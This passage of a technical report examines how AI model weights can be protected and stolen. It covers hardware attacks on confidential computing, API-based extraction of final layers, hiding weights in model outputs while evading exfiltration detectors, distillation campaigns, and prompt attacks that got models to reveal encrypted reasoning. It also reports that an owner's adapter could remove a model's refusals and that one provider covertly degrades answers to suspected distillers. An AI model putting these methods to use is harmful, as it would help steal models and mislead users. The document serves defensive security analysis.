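Here V identifies the hardwired model and its version, and M is the measurement of the chip's firmware and settings. As before, N is the verifier's challenge and K is the session's public key. The chip has to compute the adapter's hash itself, because the host could supply a false one. It should also end the session or issue a new report whenever someone loads a different adapter, since the old report would no longer be accurate.

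An adapter may also be a trade secret. A hospital might buy a chip containing a public model and load an adapter trained on its own records. That adapter would be delivered as data and stored in rewritable memory, so it would need the same encryption, key release and protection against copying as the weights on a GPU.

For ITA, even a report covering all this would be incomplete. The host selects each token, so it could alter the answer after a genuine chip had finished its computation. The verifier would also have to check the host, much as it checks a CPU and GPU together today.

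### "Cannot be changed" and "cannot be read"

An attacker who takes over the host cannot rewrite a hardwired model's fixed weights. This protects users against hidden changes to those weights after manufacture, but not against changes made earlier in the layout file. Fixing the weights in silicon does not by itself keep them secret, just as a music CD can be copied even though it can't be rewritten.

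Li likens the design to the game cartridges of the 1980s and 1990s. Players could not alter a cartridge's memory chip, but hobbyists copied many cartridges by requesting the contents of each address in turn, as a console did. ITA's weights have no addresses, so the same method would fail. Any secrecy therefore comes from leaving out a way to read out the weights, which a designer could also do with rewritable memory.

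No maker appears to claim that outsiders cannot read a hardwired model. Bajic's post and AMD's announcement promote speed and efficiency, and neither mentions keeping weights secret. Li claims only that theft would become more expensive, since dismantling a chip would cost over $50,000, compared with $2,000 to copy weights from ordinary hardware. The existing work could not have tested secrecy because its models (Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss 120B, TinyLlama and Llama 2) are all available to download, so a thief would have no reason to attack a chip containing one.

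### Correcting a flawed model

Suppose a few months after delivery, researchers find a prompt that reliably gets a model to give instructions for making a weapon. An owner using GPUs can train a corrected version, distribute it and remove the old one from the list of approved software. If the model is hardwired, the owner has to work around the flaw or replace the chip.

An adapter is the quickest workaround, and CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) confirms that HC1 supports them. Liu and colleagues leave adapters for future work. The original weights would still be on the chip, however, so anyone who could remove the adapter would get the flawed model back. To prevent this, the chip would have to run only with a current adapter signed by the owner. The same check would stop an operator from loading an adapter that removed the model's refusals. The check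 would have to be in the chip's fixed logic, since the operator could bypass one on the host.

Fixing some flaws will require new chips. Taalas's two-month estimate, if accurate, covers making the chips but not getting them to customers. Each new set of weights for HNLPU would cost an estimated $44.3 million. Liu and colleagues estimate that one system would cost $186 million over three years without updates, compared with $530 million for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. At those prices, the owner could replace the weights seven times in three years, or about once every five months, and still spend less than on the GPUs. That might be often enough for planned improvements, but it is slow for fixing a dangerous flaw.

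Li accepts that ITA does not suit models that change every month, and recommends it for stable ones that their owners update every one or two years. Li also notes that Meta released Llama 3.1 only three months after Llama 3. Once devices were in thousands of homes, the model's owner could sell a corrected version but could not make people return the old one. A verifier could reject the old version's identifier, which would protect users who check before sending a prompt, but this would not stop anyone who had kept an old chip because they wanted the flawed model from using it.

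## How well do these protections hold against someone with access to the hardware?

These protections do not hold well on an ordinary server. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly defeated the CPU protections that encrypted release depends on, using parts that cost between $50 and $1,000 or no special equipment. Nearly all the evidence concerns encrypted release, because secure weight modules do not exist yet and the models hardwired so far are free to download. Most of the attacks target the CPU and its memory rather than the GPU. That can be enough to get the weights, because the decryption key and the plaintext weights pass through the CPU first.

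### Stealing the key that signs the reports

A server CPU keeps most of its data in separate memory modules that plug into the motherboard. Someone can tap the connection with an interposer, a small board that fits between the CPU and a memory module, but they see only ciphertext because the CPU encrypts what it writes to memory.

On current server chips the ciphertext c depends only on a key k, the memory address a and the value v:

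c = Enc(k, a, v)

If the CPU writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext repeats. An attacker who has learned which values some ciphertexts represent can recognise them later without knowing the encryption key. This is especially dangerous for a program that creates digital signatures, because it may look up values from a small table in an order that depends on its secret signing key.

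In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack that exploits this repetition. It targets SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a virtual machine, on servers with DDR4 memory. The attacker needs physical access and second-hand electronics costing under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The attack takes about 45 minutes, according to a summary of that article. WireTap extracts the key that signs attestation reports, and the researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone who stole the key could use it to pose as genuine SGX hardware.

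Later that month, the group extended the attack to DDR5, the newer type of server memory, in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues). Their setup again cost under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated around $170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully up to date. Intel's SGX and TDX reports both depend on that key, so the researchers could forge either kind.

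They then used the stolen key to forge a CPU report and paired it with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. This let a chat interface for a language model pass NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE. A model owner relying on that check would have sent the decryption key to an unprotected machine, even though nobody had broken the GPU.

An attacker may not need to forge a report, because the researchers also read private keys directly from running programs, including one inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. In the bank example, the private half of the session key K sits in the same kind of memory. Anyone who recovered it could decrypt the key to the weights, then use that key to decrypt the file on the bank's disk.

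No patch exists for these physical attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that they are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for the same reason. Intel's announcement lists three generations of affected processors, including Xeon 6, which was also used in the B200 server that Asad and Grunseid tested. Intel also told the researchers that microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor, cannot change how current CPUs encrypt memory.

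### Making the processor read old data

DDRop, the attack that De Meulemeester and colleagues used to forge TDX reports in September 2026, alters what the memory holds. The parts for each device cost $159 in batches of ten, excluding research and labour. The attacker needs control of the server's software and firmware, and one short visit to fit the device. After that, the attack runs entirely in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. The researchers have published the circuit designs and firmware.

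The device makes a memory module discard selected writes without signaling this to the processor. If a discarded write was meant to replace an old value, the processor later reads the old value, which still decrypts correctly. An attacker can use this to interfere with the tables that control which memory a virtual machine can access.

On TDX, the researchers read a victim's memory and switched its virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50 per cent chance of success per attempt. Both attacks work only under TDX's default integrity setting, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Under the optional stricter setting, an attacker can still overwrite the launch measurement of their own virtual machine.

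The forged measurement is the most serious result for a model owner. The bank could start a virtual machine with a back door, give it the measurement of the approved loader, and receive the decryption key. Checking the chip's identifier would not help, because the signature would come from the chip the owner had approved.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD place the attack outside their threat models, and a simple software patch is not feasible. In 2025, a device called Battering RAM, which cost about $50, had already tampered with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek reported that its designers thought a more advanced version might work on DDR5.

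### Why server memory has this gap

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit repeatable encryption, while DDRop exploits the lack of freshness, a guarantee that memory holds the latest value written to it. A counter n that goes up with every write could address both problems:

c = Enc(k, a, n, v)

The same value would now encrypt differently each time it was written, and an old ciphertext would not match the current count. But an attacker could restore old counters along with old data, so the chip has to check the counters too. A common solution is an integrity tree with its root stored safely on the chip.

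The tree needs more updates and more storage as the protected memory grows. Suppose memory is divided into 64-byte blocks and each entry in the tree covers eight entries below it. Protecting 512 megabytes, or about 8 million blocks, takes 8 levels, while protecting one terabyte, or about 17 billion blocks, takes 12. A write may require changes at every level, and the counters also take up memory.

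Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers avoided repeatable encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel gave up that protection on servers to support a terabyte. Restoring it at that scale would require further research and new chips.

### Attacks that never open the case

An operator can also attack through software, and chip makers do promise protection against that. AMD's threat model treats both the motherboard's firmware and the hypervisor (the program that runs a server's virtual machines) as hostile. When researchers break SEV-SNP through either one, AMD normally issues a fix.

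*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on the network that carries data between the parts of an AMD processor. The motherboard's firmware sets up some of the routes, and a malicious version can misdirect the chip's security processor while it fills in the table that controls access to protected memory. SEV-SNP then reports a successful start even though the table is incomplete. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack needs no equipment and worked every time. It lets the operator read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports.

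The researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025 and published it in April 2026. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10, and the company has patched three generations of processors. But the same laboratory at ETH Zurich kept finding related flaws. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the security processor write values chosen by an attacker. *Mior* (2026) targeted the routing again and achieved much the same results as Fabricked through a separate flaw.

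Mior also needs a device such as a graphics card in the server, which an operator can easily supply. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack worked in all 1,000 tests. AMD lists a firmware fix dated August 2026 and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform update in December. A server with every Fabricked patch could therefore still have been vulnerable for months.

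*SKYFALL*, another recent software attack on AMD processors, recovers data that a virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. The researchers extracted a disk-encryption key this way, though they had altered the test machine to pause at the right moment. Another attack, StackWarp, lets a hostile host run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD released microcode fixes for it in July and October 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

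The most damaging software attack reached the secret behind AMD's signing keys. AMD gives each firmware version its own key, so that someone who breaks an old version cannot sign as a new one. The chip starts with a root seed s and hashes it repeatedly, with fewer hashes for newer versions. For version n, on a scale up to 255:

seed(n) = H applied (255 − n) times to s

Someone who has one version's seed can hash it to get the seeds for older versions, but can't reverse the hash to get a newer one. This protection fails if the attacker obtains the root seed s. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) obtained s on Milan, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software.

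Shen and Qin can now forge reports for any firmware version on an attacked chip. Updating the firmware does not help, since the attacker loads an old version. One of their two methods restarts the server 256 times, which takes about 21 hours if each restart takes five minutes. AMD published a notice in May 2026 about the first half of the attack, but the remedies that Shen and Qin propose mostly involve changing the hardware or the way it derives keys. An owner of valuable weights would be safer refusing Milan chips.

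Some GPUs are vulnerable to Rowhammer, a software attack in which a program reads one part of memory so intensively that bits flip in neighbouring parts. Researchers demonstrated two versions, GPUBreach and GPUThor, on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, not the HBM used in an H100 or B200. The Hacker News reported in August 2026 that GPUThor defeated the error correction on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 and gained full control of the host computer. Confidential computing is designed to protect data even from a hostile host, so control of the host alone would not expose the weights. A successful attack on the protected memory of an HBM card would be much more worrying.

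### One exposed machine or many false ones

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Time or success rate | What the attacker gets | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access | Under $1,000 | About 45 minutes | Intel signing key | None |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the host | Under $1,000 | One signing operation reveals the key | Intel signing key, and private keys on AMD | None |
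| DDRop | One short visit and control of the host | $159 in parts | Minutes to install | Memory contents and forged measurements on one Intel machine | None |
| Fabricked | Control of the hypervisor and firmware | None | 100% | Memory contents and forged reports on one machine | Yes |
| Mior | As for Fabricked | A graphics card or similar | 1,000 out of 1,000 | As for Fabricked | August 2026, with a further update due in December |
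| Shen and Qin's attack | Control of the host and firmware | None | 256 restarts with one method | Seed for one chip's signing keys | Design changes proposed |

DDRop, Fabricked and Mior compromise the machine under attack, but a stolen signing key does wider damage when a verifier accepts any genuine chip. A hospital could then send patient records to an unprotected computer, perhaps because an attacker had diverted its connection, even if it had never used the chip whose key was stolen. The hospital would also have reason to doubt valid reports from other machines.

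This distinction matters less to the model's owner. Every server running the model holds the same weights, so an attacker who compromises one machine can steal all of them. Key theft mainly expands the group of possible thieves from approved customers to anyone who can buy one chip of the right type. A list of approved chips keeps those strangers out, but it cannot protect the weights from a customer whose chip is on the list.

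### "Out of scope"

Chip makers do not dispute that the interposer attacks work, but say they never promised to stop them. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues agree that the makers designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator provides physical security.

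This division of labour is reasonable in a large commercial data centre. DDRop requires both opening the server and controlling its software, and a careful operator can give those jobs to different people. Cameras and locked racks raise the risk of getting caught. The model's owner can also ask for proof that the machine is in such a building. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services began introducing location checks or lists of approved CPUs after TEE.fail.

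Still, the guarantee then depends on the guards too. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a TEE as separating the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it. A cheap interposer lets the company running the chip bypass the other company's protection. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre technicians, contractors, tampering during delivery, and government orders as possible routes to the hardware. Guards would have to prevent even a few minutes of access at any point in the server's life, including before it arrived.

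Whether an attack is out of scope is also a poor guide to how hard it is to perform or fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD still released protections against it in December 2025. Some software attacks are out of scope too, including techniques for tracing a virtual machine's memory accesses, according to AMD's *TDXRay*.

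The data-centre argument fails when the customer is the suspected thief. A bank that hosts the server in its own building employs the guards, controls the host software and can take the machine offline for a week. Fabricked and DDRop would give the bank similar powers, but AMD's promise covers only Fabricked. The model's owner would be relying on the contract and the bank's reputation. These may be enough to deter a bank, but neither depends on the chip. A tamper-response enclosure around the whole server could keep an interposer out, but ordinary GPU servers don't have one.

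A contract deters a rival state even less. The state may own the data centre, intercept deliveries or order the staff to cooperate. The parts for DDRop would fit within the $1,000 budget of OC1, RAND's weakest class of attacker, although the work demands more skill. An OC5 attacker could do far more. A model owner that places today's approved GPU servers in a rival state's territory should assume that the state can obtain the weights.

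### What moving the weights on-chip would remove

If a chip received, decrypted and used the weights inside a single package, an interposer on the memory modules could not read them. The H100 already keeps its HBM inside the package, but it would also have to receive the key directly instead of through the CPU.

Keeping everything in one package would also hide which parts of memory the chip reads. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that an eavesdropper can follow a program's memory accesses because the addresses travel unencrypted. A model made of specialised parts uses only some of them for each token, so the access pattern could reveal something about the prompt.

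However, putting a secret inside a chip does not make it safe. The seed that Shen and Qin extracted was inside the processor. Physical attackers would also still have three methods that work without a memory bus.

The first uses side channels such as power consumption, which varies with the numbers a circuit processes. Li acknowledges that fixed weights produce repeatable patterns. An attacker could record these patterns over millions of cycles of ITA, Li's hardwired design, and use statistics to work out the weights.

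A model's size gives some protection. Attacks of this kind usually target keys of 128 to 256 bits, while a model with 7 billion 4-bit weights holds 28 billion bits. An attacker who recovered 256 bits per second would need about three and a half years to extract the whole model. One recording contains information about many weights, so a good method might be much faster, but Li notes that extraction at this scale would need new techniques.

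If a module keeps its weights encrypted, an attacker can target the key, which may be only 256 bits long, instead of the much larger weights. As defences, Li suggests randomising the clock timing and adding electrical noise, which would cost $2 to $5 per device, or using circuits that mask the values, which would increase the chip's area and power use by 10 to 20 per cent.

Fault injection disturbs a chip, often with a brief change in voltage, to make it skip a security check. Shen and Qin cite a 2021 attack by Buhren and colleagues that used this method on AMD's security processor and recovered signing secrets from Zen 1 through Zen 3. Moving the weights on-chip would not prevent such an attack, because the disturbance arrives through the power supply. In a secure weight module, a single fault at the right moment might make the interface output an intermediate value instead of a token. The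 module's voltage sensors and integrity monitor would have to catch the fault.

The third method is to take the chip apart. Analysts remove its layers one at a time, photograph them with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. A GPU's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so they would find no weights there. Data in a secure weight module's write-once store could survive, but it would be only ciphertext if the designers had encrypted the weights. A hardwired chip has its whole model in the wiring, so reconstructing the circuit could reveal the weights.

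### How the 25-fold figure adds up

Li claims a 25-fold increase in cost, comparing $50,000 to dismantle an ITA chip with $2,000 to copy weights from ordinary hardware. Both figures vary across the paper. In the detailed analysis, Li estimates that the software theft requires $0 in equipment and under an hour, but a chart lists $1,000. Li also gives a 50- to 500-fold increase, which would match a range of $50,000 to $500,000 divided by the chart's $1,000.

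The $50,000 looks too low on Li's own assumptions. Li estimates that the analysis would take three to six months, with equipment that costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. At those rates, $50,000 pays for five to ten days. Renting for the whole period would cost:

90 days × $5,000 = $450,000

180 days × $10,000 = $1.8 million

That would be 225 to 900 times the $2,000 baseline, although an analyst might not need the equipment every day. Li takes the costs from a 2011 paper on reverse-engineering chips and applies them to cryptographic chips. The 2011 work did not involve reading billions of weights from a chip. Taalas's HC1 has much finer wiring than ITA, which would make it harder to photograph, but an analyst who understood its shared layers could concentrate on the two layers that differ between models.

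A thief would also choose the cheapest method available. Li warns that power analysis might cost less than $50,000, but lists an oscilloscope and probes that cost $70,000 together. The software attack on ITA's first layer needs no equipment, but it recovers less than 1 per cent of the weights. The $2,000 baseline is for a GPU without confidential computing, so the 25-fold figure does not compare ITA with the protected servers an owner could use instead.

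Li considers the barrier a practical deterrent for models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train, and advises further protection for models that cost more than $50 million. Even the $1.8 million estimate is only about 2 per cent of GPT-4's reported training cost, and well within the $10 million budget of an OC4 attacker. The attacker would pay it only once, because the recovered weights would be an ordinary file.

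## What can be copied through the model's answers?

Even if a chip is perfectly sealed, someone who can only send prompts can learn a little about the model's weights from each answer, because the answer rules out any set of weights that could not have produced it.

Detailed outputs may let an attacker calculate the exact values of some of the model's weights. A rival can also train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Even without copying anything, someone can use the model for purposes the owner forbids.

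### Recovering exact weights

In its last step, a language model turns a list of h intermediate numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, by multiplying the list by a final weight matrix W:

scores = W × g(prompt)

Here g stands for all the earlier layers. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so only 4,096 of the 32,000 scores produced for each prompt can vary independently.

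Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited this mismatch. They collected the scores for many random prompts and counted how many of the lists were independent of one another. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's value of h. Standard linear algebra then extracts the final layer from the same data, but only as W × G, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix.

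Commercial interfaces did not return all the scores, but OpenAI's returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to any token's score. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a reference token, and then calculated the four tokens' scores relative to the reference token's. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them all the scores for one prompt. They attacked five of OpenAI's models with the company's permission.

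| Model | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were correct. It and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

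The attack recovers only a model's final layer, which in LLaMA 7B has about 131 million weights, or 2 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the layer before. They also found that hiding the probabilities would not have stopped it, because an attacker who could still set biases could adjust them until the top token changed, and so recover each score in about four queries. An interface that accepts and returns only tokens, like the one proposed for a secure weight module, hides the probabilities and prevents users from setting biases. An attacker could still estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but a token with a one-in-a-billion chance would almost never appear.

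### How long would a whole model take to get out?

A different attacker has taken over the software that writes the answers, and hides the weights in them. Suppose the model has a trillion weights of 4 bits each, or 500 gigabytes. If its vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂(200,000) ≈ 17.6 bits. For a service that produces 100,000 tokens per second, the shortest possible time is:

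4 × 10¹² bits ÷ (100,000 × 17.6 bits per second) ≈ 2.3 million seconds ≈ 26 days

At that speed every user would receive gibberish for 26 days. A thief who wants to go unnoticed has to hide the data in plausible text and collect it through accounts they control. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate the time in days roughly as:

T = compressed size of the model ÷ (E × N × s)

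E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.

Compression helps the thief. Companies need their compressed models to run quickly, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After repair, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was only 1.6 per cent lower. If the same worked for the trillion-weight model, the 26 days would shrink to about seven and a half. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models might go down to 0.1 bits per weight, which would cut the time to 16 hours, but for that figure they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not repair and test a model.

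RAND's example of an output cap of 400 kilobytes per hour still looks strong, since copying out the model would take about 41 years even if its weights were compressed to 1.15 bits each. But the cap allows only about 50 tokens per second, so it suits a research cluster much better than a public service.

A busy service could instead have a trusted computer repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have chosen the tokens in its answers. Legitimate runs can differ slightly, so the check must allow some variation, and a thief can hide data within it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) derives limits on how much data can be hidden this way. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a method that tests after every response while keeping the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen level. In trials on four models, it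 quickly caught attackers who ignored the random seed behind the model's choices. Some attackers who took the seed into account, and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token, escaped detection for at least 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, copying the trillion-weight model would take about 42 years.

Leaking a 256-bit key, however, would take only about 8,500 tokens, the length of a few long answers. In encrypted release, the bank's virtual machine holds the decryption key and the bank has the encrypted weights on disk, so leaking the key would be as bad as leaking all 500 gigabytes. An output limit therefore protects the weights only if the software that writes the answers cannot reach the key.

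### Training a rival on the answers

The 26-day figure does not apply to distillation, because a distiller does not need the original weights. Distillation adjusts a second model's own weights until that model, the student, answers more like the first model, the teacher. The student can be much smaller than the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes this authorised use from the adversarial kind.

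Accusations of unauthorised distillation began to attract wide attention in 2025, when OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek after the success of its cheap R1 model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gave more detailed figures, attributing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies.

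| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic does not say how long the exchanges were. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the three campaigns together collected 16 billion tokens, which the service in the example above would produce in less than two days. A cap low enough to prevent this would also shut out most paying customers. Checking the answers would not help either, since they all really came from the model.

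That September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further, naming six companies and describing distillation as the core of their development strategy. China rejects such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

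Distillers especially want the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which companies now largely hide. Some interfaces send it to the customer in an encrypted block, which the customer returns with the next request so that the provider does not have to store it. In July 2026, attackers took blocks from one conversation and asked a model in another to write out their contents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 such requests from over 4,000 users, not all of them successful. The attackers were looking for a request that would make the service decrypt a block and reveal its contents, without breaking the encryption themselves, and a sealed chip could fail in the same way.

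OpenAI linked the core of that campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

How much distillation helps is harder to establish than how often it happens. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the core question, and it cannot be determined by counting exchanges. Brown and colleagues note that student models in earlier research were usually much weaker than their teachers. The accused companies also have their own capable researchers and training data.

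OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes the most relevant experiment. OpenAI trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. Some copies were trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and others only on what a customer sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After initial training, the students with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training, they stayed ahead only when they could use the most computing power tested, and with less they fell behind, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. So hiding the reasoning withholds something useful, but perhaps not very much. The published comparison does not show how much the students gained from the visible answers, which no provider can hide.

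### Using the model without taking it

A person who wants help with a cyberattack does not need to steal or distill a model that will already help them. Companies that sell access to a model try to prevent this by refusing some customers and some requests, but refused customers can still reach the model through an intermediary. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to an Anthropic report that Tom's Hardware describes. One query that reached Claude through Moonshot's service was a request to analyze surveillance footage and had links to China's People's Liberation Army, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

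Sealing the weights in hardware would not prevent copying through the model's answers. Attestation gives the user information about the chip, but it does not identify who is behind an account. A device could require a signed authorisation with every request, but an intermediary with a valid authorisation could still resell access.

### What the restrictions cost honest users

Removing token probabilities and biases is easy and works well against the 2024 attack, but developers use biases to force answers into a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggest a list of forbidden tokens as a partial substitute. Another option they suggest is to allow both biases and probabilities, but never in the same request, which would make their attack about ten times as expensive. None of these measures does much against distillers, who can train on ordinary text.

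Adding enough random noise to the scores would also stop the extraction of weights, but it could make the model less useful. The equivalent defence against distillation is to make the answers themselves worse. The US agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a similar measure for people using its Fable 5 model to develop competing models, in a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). The model would become less effective without the user being told, and Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. A customer caught by mistake would get poor answers and not know why. The practice also conflicts with the purpose of attestation, which is meant to assure users that they are getting the model they asked for.

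The strongest reported results come from hiding the model's reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, success fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its own measures cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. Each company measured only its own service, and distillers may have gone elsewhere. Anthropic admits it does not know how long its defences will last, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

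This also causes problems for honest users. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers are charged for reasoning they cannot read, and that this reasoning often gives the first sign that an autonomous agent is going wrong. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains that Anthropic now stops new accounts from editing some earlier parts of a conversation when using certain models. Some developers have had to rewrite their software as a result. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block. It puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1 per cent, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million.

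Providers monitor queries for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical prompts or shared payment methods. Distillers respond by spreading their requests over more accounts and mixing them with ordinary traffic. They also buy logs of legitimate users' conversations, which providers can hardly detect through monitoring because the original requests were genuine.

Monitoring is especially hard when the sealed chip is on a customer's premises. If a hospital has proof that nobody outside can read its prompts, the model's owner cannot read them either. The chip could run its own filter and slow down or stop when it detected a suspicious pattern. But someone distilling the model with twenty chips could give each one a small share of the work, and detecting that would require the chips to send some information about their users' prompts to one place.

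### Why there is no proof like the one for a signing key

The designer of a digital signature scheme can state the security requirement exactly. An attacker must not be able to forge a signature on a new message, even after collecting as many signatures as they like. For good schemes, cryptographers have proved that anyone who could do this could also solve a mathematical problem they have strong reasons to think is intractable. A bank can therefore use the signatures without their helping anyone make new ones.

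Models learn from examples of text, so a large enough set of one model's answers can be used to train another. Anyone trying to prove that nothing valuable could be learned from those answers would have to explain why they were still valuable to the customer.

A narrower guarantee, such as a proof that answers do not reveal exact weights, is more plausible. Carlini and colleagues note that if W contains only 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, an attacker might be able to separate it from the unknown matrix G, since very few choices of G would give numbers of that form. Finding the right G is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known for the worst cases, and some encryption schemes rely on similar problems. But a trained model's weights may be an easy case, because nobody chooses them at random to make the problem hard, as cryptographers do with keys.

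Engineers can also prove a limit on how many bits leave a device. Gekker and colleagues report that experts ranked formal verification of security properties ninth among the most important priorities in AI security, with unauthorised exfiltration as an example of what it could prevent. A verified limit would hold even if malicious software controlled every answer, and it would be strong evidence that the weights had not been copied verbatim. But it would not limit what a rival could learn from honest answers containing the same number of bits.

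## Can the guarantee survive large models, updates, repairs and disposal?

Most of the examples so far involved a chip that received a model once and then ran it undisturbed. In practice, the largest models need several chips, firmware needs updates, parts fail, and eventually someone sells or scraps the machine. Engineers have methods for most of these problems, often borrowed from devices that store cryptographic keys, but much of the work of adapting them to AI chips remains. No technical method can count the copies people made before the weights reached the chip, or prove at the end that no copy is left.

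### How many chips a large model needs

A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least three GPUs even if each has 192 gigabytes of memory. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 usable gigabytes on a B200, so three would offer 549 and leave 49 for the conversations in progress. A busy service would probably use at least four. Eight B200s, the most that NVIDIA's encrypted links can join, have room for about 2.9 trillion such weights, so current GPUs can keep a very large model inside one server.

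Hardwired models need far more chips, because each chip stores only as many weights as its wiring can hold.

| Weights per chip | Chips for a trillion weights | Chips for DeepSeek R1 (671 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (Taalas's HC1) | 125 | 84 |
| 20 billion (planned HC2) | 50 | 34 |

Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* gives a lower figure, citing a claim by Taalas that it has already run DeepSeek R1 on 30 chips, at 12,000 tokens per second per user. Thirty HC1 chips would hold only 240 billion weights, little more than a third of the model. To hold all of it, each chip would need room for about 22 billion weights, slightly more than Taalas plans for HC2. Kaitchup calls the result a simulation, which is more plausible because Taalas had not yet built HC2.

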